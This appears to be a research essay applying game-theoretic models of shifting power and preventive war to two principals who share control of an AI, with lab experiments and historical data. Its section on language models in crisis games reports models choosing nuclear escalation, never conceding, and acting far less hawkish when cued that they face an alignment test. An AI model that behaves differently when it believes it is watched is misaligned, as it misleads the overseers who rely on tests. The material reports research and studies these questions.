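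Control of an AI probably can't move one percentage point at a time either, because data centres, board seats and copies of the weights come in large units. Take the curve with slope 8 and a discount factor of 0.9 between negotiations, where a fight reduces each side's payoff by 1, and suppose that shares can move only in steps of five points. An even split lasts. At 55 to 45 in B's favour, B expects 7.3 from fighting and 5.5 from keeping 55% forever, so it would rather fight than keep its current share. A expects about 0.7 from fighting, but conceding another five points would bring it only 0.4 now and nothing later, so they fight. If B could ask for one point at a time, A would keep giving way until B had everything.

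This makes the first division very important when the curve is steep. Giving the likely winner slightly more influence when teams merge, as Critch and Krueger suggest, looks risky in that case because the advantage might grow into complete control. An even split, frequent renegotiation and a veto for each side would be safer, but the likely winner would have less reason to join.

The clearest break in the curve comes when one principal has a usable copy of the weights and the other doesn't. As long as neither can run the AI alone, both need the agreement. After that, their positions are completely different, however the documents divide the profits. Votes have a break as well, because a member with 51% can decide alone anything that needs only a simple majority, and a member with 49% can't. The "Intelsat for AGI" plan would give the United States 52%, so the other members' security would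 depend on which decisions need more than a simple majority.

A lead large enough to be decisive would be another break, and it could matter even if the principals were wrong about where it lies or whether it exists. Fearon passes on a suggestion by the political scientist Harrison Wagner that people may not think in smooth probabilities. They may believe that they have a chance with what they hold now but would be crushed if they gave up any more. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that states have a strategic reason to race for superintelligence only if it gives a decisive military advantage and they know that it might. Being on the wrong side of the break might also be permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that the developments that concentrate power can also let those who hold it lock in their views.

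If the partners suspect that their agreement will break down, the first division should above all leave them in similar positions. For instance, neither should hold the only copy of the weights. The river example suggests that they also need similar odds of winning a dispute. Otherwise the stronger one will want more, and the weaker one won't dare to give it anything.

### Could a share bring benefits without power?

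A share in the AI yields benefits, such as profits, useful work and a say in what the AI aims at, and it also yields power over the partner. The analysis above assumes that a larger share brings more of both. If it brings only benefits, the bargain is much more stable. Fearon worked out the case where B's odds stay the same regardless of its share. With odds of 50% and the numbers used above, B asks for 60% at once, A accepts, and B never asks for more. If a larger share does bring power, A resists harder. With slope 1, B takes ten rounds to gain the same ten points, but it keeps gaining after that.

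The separation between benefits and power doesn't have to be perfect. In the linear version of the model, B's share settles at 0.5 + 0.1/(1 − b), where b is the slope. That gives 0.6 if benefits bring no power, 0.7 if the slope is 0.5 and 0.9 if it is 0.75. At a slope of 0.8, B's share reaches 1 and A has nothing left. So an agreement that weakens the link between benefits and power by half protects A fairly well, but one that weakens it by a tenth does almost nothing.

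Separation would also prevent the war at the river, because B could take 60% of the harvest while the border stayed where it was. The equivalent for a shared AI is to give the dissatisfied partner a larger share of the profits without changing who holds the keys, the chips and the right to retrain.

How the payment is made matters too. A single large payment gives B no reason to keep the peace afterwards, as Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, point out. A steady stream does, because B loses the rest of it by attacking. They show that such a stream can sustain peace between parties who are neutral about risk, even if the payments themselves shift the balance of power. If the parties dislike risk, it may fail, because the payer may be weakening itself to the point where its destruction is inevitable. (Fearon's game stays peaceful with such parties,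 so the difference seems to come from how the two models set up the bargaining.)

Each side's share of the benefits can differ only so much from its share of power. If B has a 50% chance of winning a fight, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the benefits by fighting, B will accept no less than 40% and A will let it have no more than 60%. A therefore needs a secure share of power to keep any benefits, so the bargain should fix the division of power and let the division of benefits vary.

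Benefits also turn into power over time. A principal can spend profits on chips and engineers, so one that receives 60% of them for long enough may be able to build its own AI. Services such as medical research or translation are much harder to turn into power, and a greater weight in the AI's objectives might not turn into power at all if neither principal can retrain the AI alone. The greater weight would still be a problem if the AI advised both principals on their negotiations with each other and favoured the one with more weight, but the agreement could bar the AI from giving that advice.

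Principals with formally equal control can also have unequal power. Schwarz and Sonin find that a threat is more effective if its holder can carry it out in small amounts. A manager who can only fire a worker gets less effort than one who can also impose small penalties. Similarly, a principal that hosts the data centre and can slow its partner's service by 5% has more leverage than one that can only switch everything off, which would hurt both principals.

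The principals could also build the restriction into the AI. Patell and Guest suggest that principles protecting other countries' sovereignty could go into the document that guides a model's training. A similar clause could forbid the AI to help one principal against another. But as long as models follow such documents only roughly, A has better reason to rely on holding one of the keys than on such a clause.

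## Does not knowing who will gain steady the agreement or upset it?

So far, A and B have both known that B will gain. Partners in a real AI project often don't know who will. Two companies that pool their researchers may each think that the next breakthrough could come from either team. If their prospects are equal, neither expects to decline, and Powell's condition for a breakdown doesn't hold. Problems start when one company learns more about who is likely to gain, or suspects the other of hiding such information.

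### An even chance of gaining

Suppose A and B each have a 50% chance of winning a break today. Next period, one will rise to 70% and the other will fall to 30%, with equal odds for each. B's disagreement payoff will then be 12.6 or 5.4, which averages 9, the same as today. A can get up to 11.45 by waiting but only 9 by breaking. The deal holds even if A expects only its disagreement payoff from next period on, because half of the AI today plus an average of 9 next period is worth 9.05 now. When B was certain to rise to 60%, A stayed only if it expected most of the surplus in later bargains.

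The partnership survives, but on new terms. If B turns out to be the side that gains power, it can get 12.6 by breaking the agreement, so it will no longer accept an even split, which is worth 10. A can get only 5.4 by breaking it and will settle for something between 5.4 and 7.4. An even split agreed in advance lasts through the change only if neither side's chance rises above about 56%.

Philosophers and economists have long used this kind of ignorance to explain how people could agree on fair rules. John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people find it easier to agree on a constitution when they can't foresee whom its rules will favour. A and B are in much the same position before the change, so an even split is the natural rule for them to choose. But choosing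 it doesn't make the winner keep to it afterwards. Rawls worried about the unlucky, and held that people shouldn't agree to principles they couldn't bear to live under. A and B's problem is that the lucky one can demand new terms. That prospect makes neither of them worse off in advance if they care only about averages. Partners who dislike risk would have wanted the even split as insurance, but they can't insure each other because the winner can abandon it.

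A and B may also be unsure how far power will move. Models of commitment problems usually assume that states know about the coming shift. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub drop this assumption in *Peaceful Uncertainty* (2017). In their model, states estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities, and keep revising those estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than existing models predict, and a sudden favourable change in the balance of power is less dangerous than it looks. They report that tests on power shifts and wars between states support the model. In the example, suppose B has just made an advance that will give it a 70% chance if the advantage lasts, and A thinks it has an even chance of catching up at once. A then expects B's chance to be 60% and stays in the agreement, but it would have left if it had been sure the advantage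 would last.

Doubt about the outcome of a fight may also make the parties cautious. Scholars disagree, since the same doubt could lead to miscalculation, but Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, argue that states are on average more prudent when a war's outcome is more uncertain. If A and B dislike gambling so much that each would swap its expected 0.45 per period for a certain 0.40, the bargaining surplus doubles. If they mark down other gambles in the same proportion, A will tolerate a rise in B's chance of winning to about 79% instead of 64%.

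### News that arrives before the power does

In the even-chance example, A and B find out who has gained when power shifts. By then the loser is already weaker and would get only 5.4 from breaking the agreement. But AI developers usually learn how good a model is before they can use it widely, because they see early training progress or test results weeks or months before release.

Suppose the two sides learn who will gain one period before the power shifts. Today A finds out that B's chance will rise to 70% next period, while A's own chance is still 50%. This is the earlier case of a certain rise, so A breaks the agreement. If the news had favoured A, B would have broken it instead, so not knowing who would gain only delayed the break.

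A and B can foresee this, but they would still sign. Each expects half of the AI for one period and then 9 from the break, which is worth 9.05, compared with 9 for breaking immediately. An agreement that both had to keep would be worth 10 to each. Neither has much reason to put its best engineers into a partnership worth only 0.05 more than no partnership.

News is rarely certain, however, and A has to be quite sure of it before leaving pays.

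| Chance, after the news, that B is the one to gain | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B's expected chance of winning a break next period | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| The most A can get by waiting | 11.45 | 9.40 | 8.71 | 8.03 |
| A's payoff from breaking now | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The threshold is about 86%, so an early test that only roughly predicts the final result endangers the agreement much less than one that reveals the result conclusively.

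A longer gap between news and power doesn't bring the break forward. If B will rise in three periods' time, A does best to take its half for two more periods and break just before the change. B can't prevent this by giving A more in the meantime, because A could take the extra and leave anyway. But B can still pay A to stay if it has saved enough, and its half of the benefits from two periods just covers A's shortfall of 0.97. So the worst news is the kind that leaves B no time to save up. (B might also spin out the negotiations until its new model is ready. A may find it hard to tell this from the ordinary slowness of lawyers and ministries.)

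If only B has seen the results and A doesn't know they exist, A carries on as before and the deal survives until the power has shifted. If A knows that B has seen them, A can infer from B's staying that the results favor B, since B would have left if they were bad for it.

### When one partner can invest in secret

The shifts in power discussed so far happen by chance. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in the military. When rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace prevails. When they can't, a state may be tempted to arm in secret, so that its rivals find out only after it has grown stronger. Its rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

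The same thing can happen to A and B. Suppose B can secretly train its own system, which would raise its chance of winning a break to 70% next period. The partners share the AI equally today and will split the bargaining surplus equally from next period on. If B is honest and A stays, each gets 10. If B runs the secret project and A stays, A gets 6.58 and B gets 13.42, less the cost of the project. If A breaks now, each gets 9.

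If A could see B start the project, A would break the agreement at once. That would leave B with less than 9 instead of 10, so B wouldn't start. If A can't see the project and trusts B anyway, B can gain up to 3.42 by cheating, so A has good reason not to trust B. A breaks the agreement as soon as it puts the chance of a secret project above about 29%. If A breaks at 30%, it will be wrong about B seven times out of ten.

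The only stable pattern is a mixture in which B sometimes cheats and A sometimes breaks the agreement. If A always stayed, B would always cheat, provided the project was cheap enough. But if B always cheated, A would always break the agreement. B would then be wasting its money and would stop, and A would go back to staying. If the project costs B 1, B cheats about 29% of the time and A breaks the agreement about 71% of the time. If the cost is halved, A breaks it about 85% of the time, but B cheats no more often.

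Secrecy therefore does more harm when power comes from decisions than when it comes from luck. If B's gain depends on luck, seeing into B's laboratories wouldn't change A's estimate of it. If it depends on what B chooses to do there, B can gain by cheating when the choice is hidden, and A has to allow for that. For a shared AI, better training methods are probably a harder case than bigger training runs, because a clever idea is easier to hide than a very large data centre.

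### What the partners learn from a dispute

In many models of war, fighting teaches each side how strong the other is, and they can settle once their estimates agree. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) combines this uncertainty with shifting power and finds that learning can prolong a war. A side that grows more confident that its opponent will become unacceptably strong raises its aims, and a settlement can become less likely the longer the war lasts.

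A and B could quarrel in the same way. A might suspend the partnership and ask only to see B's results. But if the results are good, A will want B to close the project, and B will have more reason than before to refuse.

Other kinds of uncertainty don't seem to do this damage. In Thucydides, Pericles told the Athenians that if they gave in to Sparta they would immediately face a larger demand, because the Spartans would see the concession as a sign of fear. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, tested this argument in a model where one side makes an offer without knowing how much a fight would cost the other. If the other side accepts, the proposer can still withdraw the offer and demand more.

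In a numerical example of the model, A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and each would win a fight half of the time. A fight costs A 0.05 and costs B either 0.05 or 0.15, and A thinks the higher figure is 70% likely. A's best move is to demand 0.65. B fights if its cost is low and accepts if its cost is high, because a high-cost B would get only 0.35 from fighting. If B accepts, A learns that B's cost is high, but A gains nothing by reopening the deal, since 0.65 was already the most that a high-cost B would give up. The outcome is the same as if the agreement had been binding. We therefore can't tell from a historical record without broken offers whether anything made the offers binding.

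Fey and colleagues found an exception. If reopening the bargain takes no time, there are also equilibria in which B fights however much fighting would hurt it, because B expects A to take back any generous offer. They also assume that relative power stays the same, which distinguishes their model from that of Wolford and colleagues. So B needn't worry that signing will reveal how much it would suffer from a break. It may have more to fear if its secret is how useful the AI is to it. Fey and colleagues mention rental markets, where a tenant who accepts a rent reveals what the place is worth to them, and the landlord can use this to set the next rent. A shared AI whose terms are renegotiated every year looks more like a rental than a sale, so the principal that benefits most may prefer to hide how much it benefits.

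### Betting on who is right

Partners may also disagree about the future, each confident in a different forecast. The theorem in which Critch and Russell worked out what an AI should do for such principals has a precise form. The AI takes a series of steps, and at each step i it makes an observation oᵢ and chooses an action aᵢ. Each principal has its own probabilities for what the AI will observe and its own utility function. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal, judged by that principal's own beliefs, without being worse for another. According to the theorem, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that at every step it chooses the action that maximises

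w₁ · P₁(o₁…oᵢ | do(a₁…aᵢ₋₁)) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o₁…oᵢ | do(a₁…aᵢ₋₁)) · E₂[U₂]

P₁(…) is the probability that principal 1 would have assigned in advance to everything the AI has observed, given the actions it took. E₁[U₁] is the utility that principal 1 would now expect from the action being considered. The AI therefore uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what is good for that principal, while the probabilities shift the weights. If the principals hold the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

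To prove this, Critch and Russell describe an AI that is in either principal 1's world or principal 2's, with probabilities w₁ and w₂, and doesn't know which. The policies that do best in this mixture are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. As observations come in, the AI uses Bayes' rule to shift probability toward the world in which they were more likely.

In the cake example, Alice and Bob start with equal weights. When the robot sees a red cake, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and halving it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, so the robot gives it all to Alice. If each had been only 60% sure of the colour they expected, the weights would have been 0.3 and 0.2, and halving would have scored 10 against 9 for giving Alice the whole cake.

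Small disagreements add up over many observations, though. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives a 60% chance to a good result in each year's test of the shared AI while B gives it 40%. After five good results in a row, A's weight is (0.6/0.4)⁵ ≈ 7.6 times B's, or about 88% of the total. Before the first test, each expects its own weight to rise to 0.52 on average, although the two weights must add up to 1.

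This shared optimism makes an agreement easier to sign. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch hoped it would help make a joint AI more attractive to two nations than a race to build separate ones. In the published version of the work, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that follows the rule and studied it in a simple environment.

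But the principal whose prediction proves wrong will want to leave. Critch and Russell accept that the benefits depend on the principals still being willing to uphold the contract once the bets are settled, and they leave for future work the case where the principals keep some control over the AI. In the running example, suppose that A is 60% sure an early test will go well, B is 60% sure it will go badly, and the winner takes the AI's whole value of 20. Each expects 12, which is better than the 10 from an even split. But the loser would have nothing and could get 9 by breaking the agreement. Only a bet that leaves the loser at least 9, and so the winner at most 11, will hold. Each then expects at most 10.2, so at least nine-tenths of the gain from betting is lost. If breaking the agreement would destroy half of the AI's value, the loser could secure only 5 that way, the winner could take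 15, and each would expect 11.

A bet about power itself can be larger. Suppose A and B each think it 60% likely that they will be the one to rise to 70%. Once one has risen, it can get 12.6 by breaking the agreement, and the other can get 5.4. A contract that gives the winner 13.6 and the loser 6.4 therefore leaves each better off than breaking would, and each expects 10.72 when signing. This works only if the bet is settled when the power moves. If a test result settles it one period earlier, the loser will break the agreement because it can still get 9 by doing so.

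## Do people and AI models break such deals in experiments?

In the models so far, A and B calculate without mistakes and care only about what they receive. Real people don't reliably do either, so researchers have paid students to play the declining and rising parties in laboratory experiments. In the largest of these, students fought more often when the theory predicted a fight. But they also fought in about 40% of the games where it predicted peace, and kept the peace at first in more than half of the games where it predicted a fight at the start.

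### Two stages and twenty tokens

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) recruited 470 students in Nanjing for *Preventive Wars*, a University of Nottingham discussion paper. Each round of their game had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player proposed a split, and the declining player accepted it or fought. A fight cost both players 5 tokens and gave the winner all 20, including any already divided. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning a fight in stage one and a 30% chance in stage two. Sessions lasted 20 rounds, usually with new pairs and roles each round, and the students earned about $10 for an hour.

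Fighting in stage one is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. Waiting is worth at most 10. A fight in stage two would be worth only 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1, so a rising player who has already handed over 10 tokens has no reason to offer more. The declining player should therefore fight at once. If its chance of winning in stage one is 70% instead of 80%, an early fight is worth only 9, and an offer of 9 or 10 should keep the peace. A binding promise about stage two should also keep the peace. The experiment tested these versions and four others.

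| Version | Cost of a fight to each player | Theory predicts | Fought in stage one | Fought in stage one after an offer of all 10 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% chance at first | 5 | Fight | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| 70% chance at first | 5 | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| 80%, binding promise | 5 | Peace | 44.3% | 31.8% (after offers of 11 or more over both stages) |
| 80%, players can chat | 5 | Fight | 28.9% | 23.1% |
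| 80%, same pair for all 20 rounds | 5 | Fight | 37.4% | 32.5% |
| 80%, expensive fight | 9 | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| 80%, cheap fight | 1 | Fight | 71.8% | 65.2% |

A bigger shift in power, a less destructive fight and the lack of a binding promise all led to more fights, as the theory predicts. Fights were most common in the condition where a fight destroyed 2 of the 20 tokens. This condition is also the closest to the running example, because the loss is a tenth of the value.

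### Why students don't do what the theory says

Rising players were responsible for many of the fights that shouldn't have happened. In the 70% version, they offered 9 or 10 tokens only about half of the time, and nearly two-thirds of the fights followed a lower offer, which gave the declining player good reason to fight. Other declining players turned down 10 certain tokens for a gamble worth 9 on average. Some of them probably made a mistake, but it lost them only 1 token on average. When a fight cost 9 tokens, refusing meant giving up 10 tokens for a gamble worth 7, and only 7.8% of players refused.

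Fairness also mattered. In stage two, a fight was worth only 1 token to the declining player, and the total offered was never below 3. Declining players still fought in 11% to 12% of those cases in the first two versions, mostly when the total was less than half of the 20 tokens. In the expensive version, they often held out for 10 tokens when anything above 7 should have satisfied them. Abbink and colleagues suggest that they were teaching the rising players a lesson. If so, the lesson worked, because the rising players almost always offered 10 and fights nearly disappeared in later rounds.

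Caution may explain why so many players kept the peace when they should have fought. In the first version, fighting at once meant an 80% chance of gaining 15 tokens and a 20% chance of losing 5. A certain 10 tokens is only slightly worse on average, and it is half of the total, which looks fair. But when fighting cost little and was worth 15 tokens on average, players refused 10 tokens about as often as they refused smaller offers, so the appeal of an equal split has limits.

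An equal split in this game requires the rising player to hand over everything in stage one, before its power has grown. The owners of an AI still in training couldn't do this, so fairness would probably do less to preserve their deal.

### Promises, chat and coin tosses

Rising players also had to announce what they planned to offer in stage two. When the plan wasn't binding, it had no detectable effect on whether the declining player fought. The declining players were right to ignore it, since the average stage-two offer in the first version was less than half a token.

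Binding promises reduced fighting by only 12 percentage points. In 42% of cases, the rising player promised less than the 11 tokens needed to make peace worthwhile, while others promised more than they had to. As a result, rising players earned 3.6 tokens per round with binding promises and 3.7 without, although the theory had predicted 9. Declining players earned 11.8 with binding promises and 10.2 without. Binding promises helped the side that received them, so a rising party might not want to give anything up for the ability to make them.

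Two minutes of free chat before each round roughly halved the number of fights, even though nothing said was binding. The players tended to agree on one of two equal splits, with either all 10 tokens first and none later, or 5 in each stage. Declining players rejected an opening offer of 5 tokens 31% of the time with chat and 66% without. Abbink and colleagues doubt that trust in the announced plans explains the effect. But accepting 5 tokens makes sense only if the declining player expects to get about 5 more later, so the chat seems to have made some unenforceable promises believable.

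Abbink and colleagues review earlier experiments on non-binding agreements, which had mixed results. In one, side payments reduced conflict only when they were binding. In another, players could settle a dispute with a coin toss, which may have reduced conflict even though the loser was free to reject the result. Some losers evidently accepted a result that Powell would expect them to reject.

### When a longer future makes things worse

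In Fearon's model, a longer future makes a deal harder to keep when power is shifting. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested this with 72 students. The players divided a prize of 1 in every period, and a fight cost each of them 0.2. The rising player's chance of winning a fight was 30% in the first period and 70% afterwards. After each period, the computer decided at random whether the game would continue. The chance of continuing was 30% for half of the students, which makes an average game last 1.4 periods, and 70% for the others, which makes it last 3.3 periods.

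In the short game, the declining player should accept an opening offer of 0.73 or more. In the long game, it should refuse even the whole first prize, because accepting is worth 1.56 in total and fighting is worth 2.13. Each student played everyone else in their session once, then played them all again. In the first pass, students refused about the same share of opening offers in both games. In the second, they refused 63% in the long game and 51% in the short one, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. The gap was much clearer for generous offers of 0.7 or more, of which they refused 61% in the long game and 35% in the short one.

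This is moderate support for the theory. The students played in only six groups of 12, and Tingley's tests don't account for possible influence among group members. The 0.2 lost by fighting is also a smaller share of the expected total in the long game (about 6%) than in the short game (14%). But Tingley cites a working paper by McBride and Skaperdas, who used a different model and also found that a longer future led to more conflict.

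Experience seems to bring people closer to the theory. One sign is the change between the two passes. Another comes from a game theory class that Tingley had play the long game, some students before a lecture on repeated games and some after. Those who played after the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to refuse an offer, though the margin of error runs from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely. So experienced negotiators may be worse than beginners at keeping the peace.

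In the Nanjing experiment, however, students who kept the same partner for all 20 rounds fought less than those who changed partners. Each fixed pair repeated the same rise in power, so a rising player who gave nothing in stage two would soon be open to attack by the weaker side again. In Tingley's game, power shifts once and stays shifted. That makes it the better guide for partners in a shared AI, who are more likely to face one large shift than 20 small repeats of it. Long relationships could also go badly in Nanjing, because a fight in one round made a fight in the next about 37 percentage points more likely.

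### From students to governments

Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that losing a few yuan is nothing like losing hundreds of millions of lives in a war. The students also knew the exact odds and date of the shift, while A and B would have to guess the odds. A fight settled everything in the experiment, but a break between A and B might not end their rivalry.

Tingley argues there is no clear reason to expect officials to respond to a longer future in the opposite way from students, though they might fight more or less often overall. For instance, his students leaned liberal, and earlier research had linked conservative views to support for preventive action. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what makes fights more likely than about how often to expect them. A company worried about its partner can infer that increasing the losses from a break should help, but not that a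 quarter of such deals would still fail.

### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have recently run similar games with language models as the players. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here compares the same bargain with and without a shift in power, as a proper test would require. The closest is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

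In one of the games with a "power transition" scenario, Claude announced nuclear posturing but threatened a strategic nuclear strike. It explained that, "as the declining hegemon", it couldn't accept the other side's territorial gains without losing ground around the world. This resembles Fearon's declining state, but the model may have been repeating ideas from the scenario or from the books on international relations in its training data. The scenario also had its own story and circumstances, so it is impossible to tell how much of the escalation came from the shift in power itself.

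No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Players that never make concessions would fight even when the rising side could offer enough to avoid a fight, so we can't tell from Payne's games whether the models respond to the size of the shift in power.

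Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. A losing player with a deadline is in a similar position to a declining party whose last good chance is about to pass. Payne warns, though, that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the scenario.

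Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested preemptive rather than preventive action. In his 320 games, played by GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, each player could attack or do nothing. The best result was to attack a player who did nothing, and the worst was to do nothing and be attacked. With two players and an unknown number of periods, 65% of games ended in war, nearly always in the first period. The share rose to 81.3% with three players and fell to 42.5% when two players could exchange public messages. When the players knew there would be exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. In their stated reasoning, the models followed the textbook argument and worked backwards from the last period. Power never shifted in these games, and Chupilkin suggests studying such shifts in future work.

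An earlier study, *The Prompt War* (2025), tests something a little closer to the preventive motive. It presented language models with possible military interventions under varied circumstances. Domestic support and the chance of victory had the most influence on nearly all of the models, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were influenced more than the others by a window of opportunity, which is the kind of consideration that should matter to a party whose power is declining.

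Small changes in wording can outweigh such effects. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) collected 12,800 judgments from 20 models. A cue that they were taking an alignment test cut their average willingness to start a war from 20.72 to 7.29, and all 20 models gave lower scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score fell from 26.83 to almost zero. So a model that plays a hawkish leader in a game may give much milder advice to a real ministry, or the reverse. Chupilkin also cautions that his results don't carry over directly to states.

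We can learn more from the games about what could go wrong if A and B let language models negotiate for them. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports an experiment without any power shift, in which copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups. One copy proposed a plan, and if any of the three voted against it, every group received a fallback payoff. Two of the four possible plans would have made everyone better off, and the group at risk always asked for one of them. Yet only 6 of 60 games ended in agreement on one of these two plans, although a proposer choosing at random would have offered one about half the time. Showing the proposer how many groups gained from each plan raised the number to 31.

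The veto itself worked, in that voters approved every offer that helped all three groups, and representatives always voted no when an offer would have cost their group points. In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, all at one group's expense, while unanimity passed only two, both of which helped everyone. A veto would protect A from a bad deal, but if a model makes the offers, A and B might fail to agree simply because nobody has checked which plans leave both better off.

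## Do declining states strike first?

The students in these experiments knew the odds and the timing of the shift in power, whereas governments have to guess both. Scholars also disagree about which side usually starts the war. Some blame the rising challenger, while Fearon and Powell argue that the state that expects to lose power has the motive to attack. The answer would help the owners of a shared AI judge which partner is more likely to break their agreement.

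### Challenger or incumbent?

The older view is power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in his 1958 textbook *World Politics* and developed with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). Organski thought peace is safest when one side is clearly stronger, and that war becomes more likely as the two approach equality. He expected the attacker to be the weaker side, one of a small group of strong countries dissatisfied with the existing international order. A challenger that is satisfied with that order has little reason to fight, however fast it grows.

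One objection is that a rising state should wait until it is stronger. If the leading state sees the rise coming, it can also meet the rising state's demands as they grow, so grievances never build up to a war.

Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the declining side's reasoning as "better now than later". Dale Copeland built a theory of major wars on the fear of decline, in which the dominant but declining power is usually the one that attacks. As Levy reports it, Copeland expects preventive war more often in a world with two dominant powers than in one with several. Where there are several, a declining state can find allies against its rival, and a war would leave it weaker against the states that stayed out. (Two AI companies with close competitors might hesitate to fight each other for the same reason.)

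In the running example, power transition theory would place the danger around the point where B catches up with A. In Powell's model, the size of the next jump in B's chance of winning a break matters far more than the starting point. If that chance rises from 45% to 55%, the deal can still hold even though B overtakes A. If it rises from 10% to 30%, A breaks the deal even though it remains much stronger than B.

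### Sixteen cases since 1500

The best-known recent version of the older view is the "Thucydides Trap" of the political scientist Graham Allison. He argues that war usually results when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, though he thinks leaders can avoid it. The idea goes back to Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta, and the phrase goes back to a 1980 lecture by the novelist Herman Wouk. Xi Jinping raised the trap with Donald Trump at both of their summits in 2026.

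Allison's team listed sixteen such rivalries since the late fifteenth century and counted twelve that ended in war. The four exceptions were Spain's rise against Portugal, America's rise against Britain, the Cold War, and Germany's rise in Europe since the 1990s.

Allison's count of twelve wars in sixteen rivalries is hard to interpret without knowing how often other pairs of great powers fought. The rivalries also lasted a long time, in one case for most of two centuries. If two states had a 2% chance of war each year, they would have a 64% chance of at least one war in 50 years and a 76% chance in 70 years. So Allison's count is compatible with a fairly small risk of war each year.

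The choice of cases is also open to question. Joseph Nye, another Harvard political scientist, objected that it isn't clear what counts as a case. Rivalries that ended in great wars are easy to find in history books, but one that ended in a trade agreement may not look like a rivalry. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, doubted that wars from periods with such different attitudes to war and power can teach us much about the present.

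Allison's table also doesn't record who attacked. The historian Arthur Waldron points to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, in which Japan, the rising power, launched a surprise attack on Russia, the established one. According to Levy, Japan feared that Russia would soon be much stronger in East Asia, because Russia was completing the Trans-Siberian Railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur. Japan had been rising for decades, which seems to support Organski, but it expected to decline relative to Russia from then on.

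The same is true of two more of Allison's wars. Germany in 1914 was rising relative to Britain, but its generals feared that by 1917 they could no longer win a war against Russia and France together. Japan in 1941 was rising relative to the United States, but Copeland argues that it attacked because it expected to be cut off from the raw materials it needed. The foreign-policy scholars Hal Brands and Michael Beckley (2021) concluded from these three cases, among others, that the greatest danger comes from a state that has risen for a long time and now expects a sharp fall. They think China fits this description better than it fits Allison's.

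Even the original example, the Peloponnesian War, is disputed. Nye, drawing on the historian Donald Kagan, argues that Athens's power had stopped growing, and that Sparta went to war because Athenian mistakes made the risk look worth taking.

Fearon's and Powell's models can accommodate all three wars because they depend on what the parties expect. That is partly a strength and partly a reason for caution, since a historian who looks hard enough can probably find some fear of decline in any government that went to war. A partner in a shared AI that has gained ground for three years may still be the declining party if it expects its rival's next model to be much better.

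### How common are preventive wars?

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counted them more systematically. He combined three standard databases covering the 79 interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 that caused more than a thousand battle casualties. The databases class states as revisionist if they want to change the existing situation. Lindley counted a war as preemptive or preventive if a non-revisionist state started it against a revisionist one. His best estimate is 29% of the wars, or about 23, with a range from 19% to 33% depending on the coding rules. The share was 15% to 18% before 1900 and 30% to 39% after 1945.

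The method can't separate preventive wars from preemptive ones, because the databases don't record how soon the attacker expected to be attacked. It probably also misses some preventive wars, since a state like Japan in 1941, which wanted to expand and feared decline, could easily count as revisionist.

Lindley also found that the states that started these wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked, whereas revisionist attackers were usually at least twice as strong as their victims. He takes the weaker states' attacks as a sign of desperation. Levy thinks weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose advantage is growing. Both could be right if many of Lindley's cases were preemptive, since a weak state that expects an invasion next week has little to lose by attacking first.

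We can't learn how often decline leads to war by counting wars alone, because that leaves out the declining states that stayed at peace. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, instead defined the preventive motive in a measurable way and estimated its effect on the probability of war. He found that the motive was often present but had "no consistent statistical impact" on whether war broke out.

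*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) reports the opposite result with a different measure. The theory is about the power leaders expect their rivals to have, but most earlier measures captured only current power, so the study used a statistical model to predict each state's future power. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it.

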